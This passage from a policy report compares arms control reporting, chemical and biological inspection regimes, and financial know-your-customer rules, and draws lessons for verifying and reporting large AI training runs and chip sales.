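The order in which Russia withdrew fits a fear of exposure. It first refused inspections, which bring foreigners onto bases. It kept exchanging data during the first year of the war, and stopped sending data and notifications, which show where weapons are, only after drones had hit a bomber base. It kept announcing launches, which reveals little that would help an attacker and lowers the risk that the other side mistakes a test for an attack.

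But fear of exposure explains only part of what Russia withheld. Russia stopped providing even its national totals, which the treaty allowed both sides to publish and which would not help an attacker find targets. Earlier databases had also listed the bases, and satellites could see them. In June 2025, more than two years after Russia's last notification, Ukrainian drones destroyed bombers at bases as far away as Siberia. The attackers evidently did not need current treaty data, although it could have made their planning easier.

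Russia's conditions for returning to New START were mostly about the war in Ukraine. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said the suspension would last at least until Washington dropped its "hostile policy", above all over Ukraine (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). The Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START* reports that Russia also demanded that Britain and France join arms control talks. Their participation would not have reduced what American inspectors learned in Russia. *Russia Suspends the New START Treaty*, from the Polish research institute PISM, concludes that Moscow was threatening an arms race to win concessions over Ukraine.

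The war was therefore probably the main cause, partly because it raised the transparency cost. A state has more to fear from inspectors whose government is arming its enemy. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, leakage increased while the value of cooperation fell. An offer to exchange only totals, without bases or locations, would have helped to distinguish Russia's fear of leakage from a loss of interest in cooperating. Washington came close to making such an offer when it published its own totals, but Russia did not publish its totals in return.

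### Other reporting systems

New START required a great deal of its two members. Other systems have more members, and most require less of each.

| System | What members report | Who can read it | Is it checked? | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Document | Troops, major weapons, military budgets and large exercises in Europe and Central Asia | Members | Yes, through a limited number of visits | 57 states; Russia stopped sending annual data in 2023 |
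| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | Tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons | Members | Yes, through regular inspections | 30 parties at its height; Russia stopped in 2007 and left in 2023, and NATO members then suspended it |
| Biological Weapons Convention reports | Laboratories, defence research, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants | Members, or everyone if the reporting state agrees | No | Record of 113 out of 189 parties; rising |
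| UN Register of Conventional Arms | Imports and exports of major weapons | Everyone | No, but readers can compare buyers' and sellers' figures | Over 100 states a year in the early 2000s, but only about half as many by the late 2010s |
| Hague Code of Conduct | Advance notice of missile and space launches, plus a yearly statement of policy | Members | No | Over 140 states; China, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan are outside |

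The two European systems are reciprocal and include visits, and both have suffered from Russia's conflict with the West. In 2007 Russia suspended the conventional forces treaty, complaining that NATO members had not ratified an updated version. In 2011 the United States responded by withholding its own data from Russia, the same sequence as with New START.

A state can also take part in a system and reveal little. The Vienna Document requires a host to invite observers when an exercise involves 13,000 or more troops. Russia declared 12,700 for its 2017 Zapad exercise, but Western governments believed the true number was much higher. If an AI regime required reports only above a fixed amount of computation, declared training runs could cluster just below that threshold in the same way.

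Reporting under the Biological Weapons Convention has become more common. In the early 2010s, about 70 states reported each year. By 12 September 2025, 108 had reported that year and a new record was likely, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...* (2025). The unit has only four staff, and nobody verifies the reports because negotiations on an inspection protocol failed in 2001. In *BWC Confidence Building Measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues identify several problems, including low participation, doubts about completeness and accuracy, a lack of analysis, and restricted access to many reports.

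Of the 19 parties in the Middle East, only Comoros and Sudan have never reported, probably more because they lack staff and attention than because they fear exposure. Comoros joined in February 2025 and held a workshop that summer that covered how to prepare the report. Sudan has been fighting a civil war since 2023. Iran and Saudi Arabia both report regularly, though neither applies the IAEA's Additional Protocol. A government that resists inspectors may still be willing to send an annual form that nobody checks.

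The expert groups that review the UN Register have mostly blamed missing reports on "reporting fatigue", too few trained officials and doubts about the register's usefulness. Many of these reports would have listed no purchases or sales, so secrecy is an unlikely reason for their absence. Some states have political objections. Most Arab governments have stayed out, arguing that the register should also cover weapons of mass destruction, which would include Israel's. China stopped reporting in 1998 because the United States had listed its arms sales to Taiwan, and it did not resume until 2007.

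The register can still cover much of the arms trade when buyers don't report, because the seller may report the same deal. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so sellers' reports could similarly cover customers who refuse to report. Those reports would show where the chips first went, but not where they ended up or how their owners used them.

The Hague Code requires very little, yet several states with missile programmes have not joined. Brazil, Egypt and Saudi Arabia have also stayed out of both the code and the Additional Protocol. China took part in drafting the code but did not subscribe. It has given notice of some launches by other means, including a test over the Pacific in 2024. This suggests that China objects less to announcing launches than to a standing duty to announce them.

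### China's argument for secrecy

China has long rejected three-way talks on nuclear reductions, arguing that it has far fewer weapons than the United States or Russia (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). It has more than 600 warheads, while the other two are each believed to have over 5,000 (AP, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026). In February 2026, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said that his country would not join such negotiations "at this stage" and that the United States and Russia should make cuts first.

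Chinese officials and scholars also argue that transparency favours the stronger side, because a country with few weapons depends on keeping their locations secret from its enemies. They would rather discuss intentions, such as China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, than numbers and locations.

Equal disclosure does much more harm to the weaker side. Suppose one country has 100 missiles and its rival has 1,000, and an attacking missile has a 90 per cent chance of destroying a target whose location is known. If the stronger country knows where all 100 are, it can attack and leave only 10. If it can find only 60, then 46 survive, which may be enough to deter it. The weaker country gains much less from the same openness. Even if it uses all 100 of its missiles, 910 of its rival's will survive.

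Secrecy about the total also helps the weaker side. An attacker that has found 60 missiles cannot know whether it has found them all unless it knows how many there are. The confidentiality rules in New START would not address this problem, because the country China worries about most would receive the data.

The main argument against secrecy is that it leads rivals to prepare for the worst. American officials cite the growth of China's arsenal as a reason to demand a new kind of treaty and possibly to enlarge their own forces. Perkovich writes in *No Losers* that without arms control or other mutual restraints, all three powers tend towards worst-case thinking. If China's secrecy encourages an American build-up, China may end up less safe than if it had disclosed more.

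China's argument also weakens as its arsenal grows. Perkovich says one reason for the expansion is protection against a pre-emptive American strike. If the expansion succeeds, China will depend less on hiding its numbers. Britain has fewer warheads than China, yet it published a stockpile ceiling and other figures before becoming more secretive in 2021. The comparison is imperfect because Britain's weapons are on submarines, which are hard to find however many warheads Britain has.

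On balance, China has a strong case against disclosing the exact locations of its weapons and a weaker one against giving a total or a range. Even if disclosure were harmless, China would have little reason to accept a limit while it is still building up its arsenal, so its refusal is not good evidence that transparency costs alone deter participation.

In a small change, China, Russia and the United States agreed at their November 2026 summit in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Xi's statement did not repeat the demand that the other two make deep cuts before China joins arms control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But the leaders set no timetable, and Trump said China responds to American requests for restraint by asking whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons.

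A country that is behind in AI could make a similar argument. If it has only a few large data centres, publishing all their locations would give a rival a short list of targets for sabotage. A leading country with many sites would lose less by doing the same. Equal reporting duties may therefore seem unfair to the country with fewer sites.

### Which features go with high reporting

States report most widely when the form is simple, nobody checks it and they can keep it from the public. Help with reporting probably matters too. A new electronic platform for biological weapons reports opened in 2024, and the European Union has paid for regional training. But reporting was rising before then, so these measures cannot explain the whole increase.

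Closely checked exchanges provide much better information but depend on relations between a few governments. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, rates the intensity of verification in 31 arms control agreements on a 100-point scale, giving New START 56.84 and the Biological Weapons Convention 18.82. The four highest scorers were START, New START, the 1987 missile treaty and the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. None of the four is still in operation, while reporting under the convention is near its record high. The scores depend on the researchers' choice of weights, but other reasonable weights would probably still put New START far above the convention.

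Reciprocity gives countries a reason to keep reporting, but it can also speed an exchange's collapse. Under New START, a country that stopped reporting lost the other side's data, whereas anyone can read the UN Register without contributing to it. Withholding data in response leaves both sides with less information. After Russia suspended its participation in New START, neither it nor the United States received the other's database.

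This comparison cannot show that any of these features causes high or low reporting, because there are only a few systems and the war in Ukraine affected three of them at once. Governments also choose the design. Wan and colleagues argue that the United States and the Soviet Union could agree on strict verification because both had the incentive and ability to demand it. That balance may have produced both the strict rules and the years of reliable reporting.

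Comparing one country's behaviour across several systems removes some of these problems. Russia dropped inspections but kept launch notices, and Iran sends reports on biology while restricting nuclear inspectors. In both cases the country kept the disclosure that exposed less. But the systems also differ in subject and in what members get in return, so these cases do not isolate the effect of transparency costs.

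## Why chemical firms accepted inspection and biotechnology firms did not

Most arms treaties open military bases and government laboratories to inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also opens private factories, and the main American trade association for chemical makers campaigned for it. In 2001 the United States rejected a similar but milder plan for biology, which American drug companies also opposed. Commercial equipment can make weapons in both fields, so comparing them helps show why companies accept or resist inspection.

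### A routine chemical inspection

Many ingredients of chemical weapons have civilian uses. Thiodiglycol is a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, and a single reaction turns it into mustard agent. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and has a separate category for plants that make other organic chemicals in bulk.

| Group | What it covers | Yearly amount that opens a site to inspection | Minimum notice | Longest inspection |
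|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapons agents with little or no civilian use | Any declared production | 24 hours | No limit |
| Schedule 2 | Chemicals with limited commercial use, such as thiodiglycol | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Old weapons agents and ingredients that industry uses in bulk | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
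| Other plants | Organic chemicals outside the lists | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

A company that makes thiodiglycol tells its government each year how much it produced, used and traded, and what it expects to do next year. The government passes this to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which chooses sites by weighing their risk and the time since the last visit. The declaration does not describe how the company makes anything. The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for British firms, sets out what happens next:

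1. Officials telephone the company as soon as the OPCW gives notice. Two to four inspectors usually come, and government escorts check their equipment against an approved list.
2. The company briefs the inspectors for up to three hours and points out anything confidential. The company, the escorts and the inspectors then agree which areas to visit and in what order.
3. The inspectors tour the production plant, stores, laboratories and waste treatment, and often the first-aid room.
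4. They compare the declaration with the company's records by calculating a mass balance. If a plant made 100 tonnes and its records of sales, use, waste and stock account for only 85, the company has to explain the other 15.
5. The inspectors draft a report within 24 hours, and the company can ask them to take out sensitive business information. The escorts check that the inspectors have erased their hard drives and carry away no documents without consent.

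The company can use managed access throughout the visit. It may cover equipment, limit how many inspectors enter a room, or let them choose one filing cabinet to open instead of opening every cabinet. The guide advises companies to do this sparingly because routine use looks suspicious. If inspectors see too little to rule out a violation, they record an "uncertainty", which suggests to every member state that the country is breaking the treaty. In Britain, the company could also face prosecution.

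Inspectors seldom ask for samples. When they do, the company's staff take them, and the analysis happens on site if possible. Samples go to an outside laboratory only as a last resort. The American law that implements the convention is stricter and forbids samples from leaving the country. This protects companies' recipes, but it also prevents foreign laboratories from settling a disputed result.

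Under the treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, inspectors may request only what they need and may not record collateral information, meaning unrelated things they happen to learn. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. Where it can, the OPCW stores data in a form that does not identify the plant, and the most sensitive drawings can stay locked up at the site. During the treaty talks, a paper from IAI, an Italian foreign-policy institute, had warned that a "need to know" rule would probably fail without such procedures.

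The Annex leaves companies with one large risk, because the OPCW accepts no liability if its staff leak a secret. Its director-general can discipline the culprit and, in serious cases, lift their legal immunity, but neither step compensates the company. American firms wanted their own government to pay for such losses, and in 1998 Congress gave them the right to sue the federal government.

### How the industry came to support the treaty

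American chemical companies had not always favoured arms control. Some lobbied successfully against Senate approval of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons. The industry later learned from public anger over napalm and Agent Orange in Vietnam that military work could ruin its reputation, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress.

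The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose 180 members owned more than 90 per cent of American production capacity, began supporting a ban on chemical weapons in 1978. Its members no longer made them, so a ban would cost them no sales. They also expected good publicity and preferred shaping a treaty to having one imposed on them. From the late 1980s, senior executives met American negotiators regularly, and trade associations from several countries advised the diplomats in Geneva. Fred Webber, the association's president, told the Senate in 1997 that the industry had helped write the inspection rules and had put them through "live-fire tests over and over again" (FAS's *Industry, business support CWC*). The US Department of Commerce also tested its declaration forms on companies and revised them.

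In June 1991 the association and its foreign counterparts asked for more plants to face inspection. The draft then covered mainly producers of dual-use chemicals, most of them in Western countries. The companies proposed that any plant able to make weapons agents or their ingredients be subject to random inspection, which would spread the burden across more countries and give each firm only a small chance of a visit. The American government liked the idea at first, but then worried about sensitive military sites that held the same chemicals and negotiated a narrower rule. Some developing countries also wanted less coverage. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that protecting national security secrets had been a much greater problem in the talks than protecting commercial ones.

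Companies in countries that stayed out of the convention also stood to lose sales. Three years after it took effect, members had to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. To export Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members, they had to obtain certificates stating how the buyer would use them. American companies would have faced these limits if the Senate had refused to ratify. The association estimated that this put $600 million in annual sales at risk, a figure that the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Industry strongly supports CWC* used in the ratification campaign. Webber put the industry's exports at $60 billion in a letter that appears in FAS's *Business backs the CWC*, so the threatened sales were about 1 per cent of exports.

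Opponents thought trade explained the industry's position. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* suggested that the association might be hoping for easier sales to countries such as Iran. But by then the association had backed a ban for almost two decades, for reasons that originally had nothing to do with export limits. The limits more likely strengthened existing support and gave senators a reason to hurry. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect.

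Owners of smaller chemical businesses complained to the Senate about the burden. A firm that makes small batches to order has to amend its forecasts far more often than one that makes a single product all year. But the large companies already employed people to fill in forms. One manufacturer with 50,000 staff had about 1,700 who spent most of their time on environmental and statistical returns, so another return made little difference.

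### The record since 1997

The convention had 193 members in 2025, with only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan outside. Many members have little industry to inspect. By the deadline of 31 March 2026, 66 states had reported relevant activities for 2025 and six more had reported none, according to the OPCW (2026). The organisation completed its 3,000th industry inspection in August 2015 (Diplomat Magazine, 2015). It planned 241 inspections a year before the pandemic and 200 in both 2024 and 2025. Britain collects data from about 350 organisations a year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, and receives about ten inspections. Any member may demand a *challenge inspection* of any site in another member's territory at 12 hours' notice, but none has done so.

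The best-known breach of confidentiality, which did not involve industry, was the 2019 leak of an internal OPCW paper that questioned the organisation's findings on an attack in the Syrian town of Douma (SABC News). In *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General*, Melono (2020) told member states that she had led the investigation into the leak with two outside experts. The director-general then announced that two former officials had broken the confidentiality rules.

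No comparable leak of a company's secrets has become public. The 20-member commission set up to settle confidentiality disputes between states and the OPCW was practising on a simulated case at its 2018 annual meeting. This evidence is encouraging but incomplete, because a company might never discover a theft or might prefer not to disclose one. The 1993 congressional study predicted that the added danger would be small, because industrial spies have many easier methods.

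### The biological protocol of 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, only voluntary annual reports that nobody checks. From 1995 governments negotiated a protocol to add inspectors, and in March 2001 the chairman of the talks, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, issued a compromise text. It would have required members to declare their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories, and many sites that made vaccines or handled listed dangerous agents. A new organisation would have made up to 120 visits a year, many to randomly chosen sites.

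These visits would have been gentler than a chemical inspection. A randomly chosen site would have had two weeks' notice, and the host government would have decided how much the visitors saw. A state could also have requested an investigation of a suspicious facility, but this would have needed a majority vote of the organisation's council, whereas a chemical challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the chemical organisation's council votes to stop it. The confidentiality article closely followed the chemical one, including the duty to work in the "least intrusive manner". A lack of safeguards for secrets therefore cannot explain why the drug companies objected.

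The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, a trade association, could accept investigations based on evidence but opposed routine visits. A visitor who finds out which organisms a company grows, and in what equipment, may learn about a product years before it reaches the market. Theft is also easier than in chemistry, because a thief can regrow a production strain from a few cells. And a visit from biological weapons inspectors might alarm customers even if the company had done nothing wrong.

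In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text, saying it would do little to catch or deter cheats while putting "national security and confidential business information at risk". CBW Events, a British service that reports on the talks, notes that by refusing the negotiating group's work, the United States implicitly rejected both the chairman's text and the longer draft behind it.

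Several governments had tested such visits during the 1990s, including Canada with the Netherlands and Britain with Brazil. They generally reported that hosts could protect commercial secrets while visitors could still judge whether a declaration was accurate. These trials are good evidence about confidentiality but weak evidence about catching cheats, because the hosts were cooperative and had nothing to hide.

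Iraq was a harder test. UN inspectors first visited the Al Hakam plant in 1991, when Iraq said it made animal feed, and Iraq did not admit to producing biological weapons until 1995. A form of mass balance finally discredited Iraq's story. Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use, and could not account for much of it.

Supporters of the protocol, among them Graham Pearson and Malcolm Dando of Bradford University, replied that it should be compared with the existing system, which had no visits. Under the protocol, a cheat would have had to lie on a declaration and then maintain the lie in front of visitors. Supporters also pointed out that the chemical convention already allowed stronger inspections, and that American negotiators had pressed for some of the limits that Washington now called weaknesses. The last point shows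 that Washington was inconsistent, but it doesn't make the weakened protocol any better at finding weapons.

### Where the biological talks stand

Governments put verification back on the agenda in 2022 by setting up a working group, whose last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. By the end of the August session, delegates had formally or provisionally agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The report could still fail because the group works by consensus, and any state could then drop what it has accepted. Iran and Russia have both raised objections in recent sessions.

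Even if the talks succeeded completely, they would not start inspections. According to CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026), delegates agree that the 2027 review conference should create another group to discuss compliance and verification. They have disagreed about whether that group should consider legally binding measures and which parts of the treaty it should cover. The United States wanted it to concentrate on the articles that ban the weapons and require their destruction. Others wanted a broader scope, which for some included the promise to share peaceful technology. A compromise in August settled most of the wording on scope.

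The fiercest arguments are about export controls, which NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* also describes as deeply contested. Commercial secrets hardly come up, probably because nobody has yet proposed visits that companies might object to.

### Weighing the explanations

Chemical violations are easier to detect than biological ones, and this probably matters a great deal. Making a militarily useful stock of nerve agent takes tonnes of ingredients and leaves invoices and waste, whereas a biological programme can start from one vial and destroy its product before inspectors arrive. A biological inspection therefore proves less than a chemical one, while exposing about as much about the firm. The difference in detectability is one of degree, since tonnes of nutrients gave away Iraq's biological programme. Vaynman and Volpe describe both industries as integrated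 into many sectors of the economy, so that integration does not explain why their firms responded differently to inspection.

The value of biotechnology secrets explains less of the industry's resistance than drug companies suggested. These companies already let drug regulators, including foreign ones, examine their factories and records in far more detail than the protocol would have allowed, because they cannot sell a medicine without approval. Regulators are also more familiar to them than a team that might include a rival country's citizens, but the main difference is that regulators control access to a market and the protocol's visitors would not have. The protocol offered the companies very little in return for visits. It had no ban on trade with non-members like the chemical treaty's, so an American refusal put no sales at risk.

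Chemical companies clearly improved the chemical rules by helping to draft them. Their part in the drafting is less clearly the cause of their support, because they had already decided that a ban would suit them when they joined in. Drug companies did not have the kind of reputational damage that Agent Orange had done to chemical companies. Inviting drug companies earlier might have produced a protocol they disliked less, but it would not have given them a reason to want one.

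Biodefence secrecy seems to explain better than industry opposition why only the United States rejected the chairman's text outright. Britain, Germany and other European countries also had large drug industries, and their companies also disliked random visits, yet their governments supported the protocol. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that American agencies had secretly built a model germ bomb and a small germ factory and were planning to make a more potent anthrax, all for defensive research. Visits might have exposed this work or raised questions about whether it was legal. A decade earlier, the United States had also narrowed the chemical inspection rules to protect military sites. Company opposition made the refusal easier to defend at home, but it was probably not decisive.

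### Which industry AI computing resembles

Large AI training runs are closer to chemical production than to biotechnology in how they could be detected, because they use many chip-hours, which can be counted. Inspectors could account for a data centre's chip-hours as they account for materials at a chemical plant. Ten thousand chips running for 30 days supply 7.2 million chip-hours, and declared jobs, repairs and idle time should add up to that total. A hidden run of two million chip-hours would leave a gap as obvious as missing tonnes of thiodiglycol.

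A chemist can test a drum to learn what is in it, but an hour of computing looks much the same whether the chip is working on a translation tool or a weapon. Counting computing hours therefore shows the size of a run but not its purpose.

AI firms' secrets are more like those of biotechnology firms than those of chemical firms. A thief who copies a trained model has the whole product, just as one who takes a few cells of a production strain does. Data centres with military customers also raise the same problem as biodefence, because a government could refuse visits that its companies were willing to accept.

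The chemical companies' support is weak evidence of how AI developers will behave, because the convention banned weapons the companies had already stopped making, while large training runs are central to the developers' business. A rule that only required developers to declare these runs would threaten them less than a ban, but they would still be disclosing their most valuable work. The chemical industry also had 19 years between first supporting a treaty and the treaty taking effect, and it used that time to test inspections in real plants and change the rules that didn't work.

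## Know-your-customer rules in finance: who leaves when identity must be shown

Financial regulators rely more on middlemen than chemical inspectors, who visit the company they want to check. Regulators require banks, company agents and currency exchanges to identify their customers, and sometimes to report what those customers own. Governments use these know-your-customer (KYC) rules against money laundering, tax evasion and the financing of terrorism. They have considered similar rules for sellers of cloud computing and AI chips, but the financial rules have a much longer record and cover millions of customers whose behaviour researchers can measure.

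### Two ways to lose a customer

The state requires gatekeepers such as banks to check who their customers are, and punishes them if they fail. A bank asks for a passport, a tax number or the name of a company's owner. A customer who does not want to answer can go elsewhere. The bank can also drop a customer, which bankers call *de-risking*, even if that customer is willing to answer, because the checks cost more than the account earns.

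A customer asked to prove their identity weighs the same considerations as a country buying a reactor, but the alternative is a bank that doesn't ask for identification rather than a less demanding supplier.

A bank weighs what an account earns against what it costs to keep. Suppose a bank earns $120 a year from an ordinary account, spends $80 on checks and reports, and faces a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $60,000 fine for a mistake, an expected cost of $60. It loses $20 a year, so it closes the account even if the customer is honest. It keeps an account that earns $2,000 a year with the same costs.

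Better confidentiality might keep customers who are reluctant to identify themselves, but it would not change a bank's calculation of whether they are worth serving. Cheaper identity checks and lighter penalties for honest errors would change that calculation.

### FATCA and the Americans whom banks turned away

The US Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) of 2010 requires foreign banks to identify their American customers and report their accounts to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, directly or through the banks' own governments. If a bank refuses, anyone making certain payments to it from the United States, such as interest and dividends, must withhold 30 per cent. This penalty applies even to payments unrelated to American customers.

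Few banks could afford that. Belnap, Thornock and Williams (2018) report in *The Long Arm of the U.S. Tax Law* that 113 countries had signed agreements to implement FATCA by 2018, and that tax havens were more likely to sign than other countries and signed sooner. They also looked for 5,488 foreign financial firms on the IRS's list of participants and found all but 18. The work was preliminary, with the matching only about half done. The firms came from a commercial database, so they are probably larger and better connected than average, but the threat plainly worked on the banks that mattered most.

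Belnap and colleagues also estimate that profits at deposit-taking institutions fell by 1.2 per cent of assets compared with less affected firms. That is more than half the average return in their sample, 2.2 per cent, which seems too large an effect for a reporting rule. They describe the figure as a rough approximation.

Some Americans abroad lost their bank accounts. For *Foreign Asset Reporting* (2019), GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, held interviews and focus groups in Canada, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. People in four of the five countries described banks that had closed Americans' accounts or refused to open new ones. Banking associations and tax advisers explained that an ordinary American customer brought in little profit and a risk of penalties, and that smaller institutions were the most likely to refuse them. One participant said banks in his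 country would accept an American who had more than $500,000. GAO warns that these interviews cannot show how common the problem was.

Some foreign companies and churches also avoided giving Americans posts with signing power over their accounts, because the American might then have to report those accounts to the US government. The law did not target these organisations, but it could expose their account information as a side effect.

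Approved requests to give up US citizenship rose from 1,601 in 2011 to 4,449 in 2016, a small number compared with the several million Americans living abroad. Interviewees and embassy documents cited FATCA as a reason in some cases, but nobody knows how many.

A bank could satisfy FATCA by registering and then closing its American customers' accounts, which left it little to report. The near-complete participation of banks therefore does not measure how many customers kept their access. The IRS also struggled to match the banks' reports to tax returns because of missing or wrong taxpayer numbers.

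### Where the offshore money went

Other governments adopted a version of the idea. Under the Common Reporting Standard (CRS), which the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published in 2014, banks report foreign customers' accounts to the local tax authority, which sends the data to each customer's home country every year. A country generally has to supply data in order to receive it. By 2025, 125 tax administrations were taking part. The United States has not joined and instead receives data on Americans through FATCA. Noked calls this approach one-sided in *Should the United States Adopt CRS?*

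*Cross-Border Tax Evasion after the Common Reporting Standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2018) uses international banking statistics from late 2014 to late 2017 to compare deposits in tax havens with deposits in other countries, before and after each place passed its law implementing the standard. Haven deposits fell by 11.9 per cent relative to the others, or about $46 billion. With EU members left out, because they already had their own exchange system, the fall was 27.9 per cent.

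Foreign deposits in the United States then rose by 10.9 per cent, or about $60 billion, relative to other non-haven countries. The timing suggests that some savers moved money to the one large financial centre outside the system. But the increase exceeds the fall in the havens studied, so part of it must have come from elsewhere. The statistics also do not track individuals' money.

*Hidden Treasures* (Beer, Coelho and Leduc, 2019) found a larger effect over a longer period. Using data from 39 reporting countries, it estimates that automatic exchange cut foreign-owned deposits in offshore centres by 25 per cent on average.

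Deposits are a poor measure of success, though. They stay the same when a Dane keeps a Swiss account and starts paying tax on it, as the rule intended, and they fall in the havens when someone moves undeclared money to Miami. Total offshore wealth did not fall after the CRS began, according to *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (Parrinello, 2026), a review for the EU Tax Observatory, a research centre in Paris. But Danish tax records suggest that the exchange closed about 70 per cent of Denmark's offshore tax gap. Parrinello doubts that every country has done as well, partly because the wealth havens report is about 40 per cent below independent estimates of what they hold.

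Part of the explanation is the fixed cost of hiding money. Suppose offshore savings earn 3 per cent a year and the owner's country taxes that income at 30 per cent. Hiding $100,000 saves $900 a year, and hiding $10 million saves $90,000. If a company structure that escapes reporting costs $10,000 a year to run, only the owner with $10 million will buy one. The figures from 16 countries fit this pattern, with companies and similar entities holding 3 per cent of the reported accounts but 48 per cent of the reported wealth.

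*When Bankers Become Informants* (Bomare and Collin, 2025) draws on leaked records of 37,000 accounts at a bank in the Isle of Man. For 81 per cent of the wealth that residents of participating countries kept there, the rules required investment managers, trust companies and other intermediaries to report, instead of the bank. Some clients controlled the intermediary and so would have been reporting on themselves.

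Of the remaining 19 per cent, the bank reported about half. It did not have to report roughly another third because of gaps in the rules. Bomare and Collin could not tell why the rest went unreported, though they may have misclassified some clients. The bank itself thus reported less than a tenth of the total, although the intermediaries may have reported more. It reported nearly all accounts that people held in their own names.

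Clients also acted before the first reports went out. Companies whose owners lived in a country joining an exchange were about 10 per cent more likely than others to close their accounts after the announcement. Individuals waited until three months before a reporting period began, when they were about 3 per cent more likely to close theirs. The number of reportable individuals at the bank then fell relative to the number of other individuals, but the number of reportable company owners did not, presumably because new ones replaced those who left. These findings come from one bank, whose clients may have been unusually good at finding gaps.

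Other savers bought assets that the CRS does not cover, such as property. About $45 billion, or roughly 9 per cent of the money that left tax havens between 2013 and 2016, went into British property. By January 2026, 76 countries had committed to exchange data on crypto-assets, but only 26 had done so for property. Some people bought a second citizenship so that banks would send their data to the wrong country. After governments began selling citizenship, deposits in tax havens from those countries rose by about 50 per cent.

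Enforcement differs greatly between havens. *Lost in Information* (Alstadsæter, Casi and colleagues, 2024) combined a database of national enforcement with records of bank transfers into Norway. Parrinello reports that strict enforcement raised the amount of money returning to Norway by up to 73 per cent, while weak enforcement had no effect. *Hide seek hide* (2024), a working paper from the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, finds that between 2011 and 2019 investors moved assets to places that were, or had become, relatively secretive. The effect was stronger for money from poorer countries.

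### Buying a company without showing a passport

People who hide money behind a company usually need an agent to set it up. International standards require agents to identify the person behind each *shell company*, a company with no real business of its own. The Global Shell Games experiment tested whether agents do this, and *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares its two rounds.

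The researchers posed as consultants and emailed agents to ask what a company would cost and which identity documents they would need. In 2010–11 they made 7,146 approaches to almost 3,800 agents in over 170 jurisdictions, and in 2020–21 they made about 5,400.

| Agent's response | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused the business | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Asked for certified photo identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
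| Asked for identification without certification | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Asked for no identification | 8.7% | 10% |

In the first round, 22 per cent of the agents who replied asked for no identification. The second round showed no visible improvement after ten years of stricter laws, although the two rounds used different pools of agents and the changes are small. These replies also came before any sale was completed, so some agents might have asked for a passport later.

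Surprisingly, the worst offenders were in OECD countries. A customer would have had to contact more than 25 agents in offshore centres to find one who asked for nothing, but only about ten in OECD countries. In the United States, 274 of the 660 agents' replies broke the rule. Rich countries had pressed offshore havens to be stricter but had been easier on their own firms, so someone seeking secrecy could find it more easily in Delaware than on a typical offshore island.

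*Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reports that when an email hinted at terrorism or mentioned the IRS, fewer agents offered an anonymous company, but fewer asked for proper identification too. This suggests that some agents dropped the customer instead of checking. An offer to pay extra made agents less likely to follow the identification rule, and a reminder of international law had no significant effect.

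The same three researchers then approached the world's internationally connected banks on behalf of shell companies they had created. Some of the companies looked harmless, while others suggested corruption, tax evasion or terrorist financing. *Banking bad* (2024) reports that banks barely distinguished between them and were just as indifferent to how much money was on offer. The researchers suspect that banks were acting out of habit. This seems to conflict with what GAO heard about banks weighing the profit from each American customer against the risk. Both could be true if managers decide which kinds of customer to avoid and staff then handle individual enquiries by routine. In that case, an honest customer from an avoided group would lose an account, while a criminal who looked like an acceptable customer would get one.

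### Identity checks at crypto exchanges

Until October 2018, ShapeShift let people swap one cryptocurrency for another without opening an account. It lost 95 per cent of its users after it began checking identities, according to *Erik Voorhees* (2020), CoinDesk's article about the company's founder.

Yousaf, Kappos and Meiklejohn (2018), in *Tracing Transactions Across Cryptocurrency Ledgers*, collected 2.8 million ShapeShift trades from the 13 months around the change. They counted trades before and after it in three "privacy coins", which have features that help conceal who is paying whom.

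| Coin | Daily trades selling it, before and after | Daily trades buying it, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Monero | 136, then 47 | 316, then 62 |
| Dash | 128, then 81 | 103, then 42 |
| Zcash | 164, then 116 | 69, then 43 |

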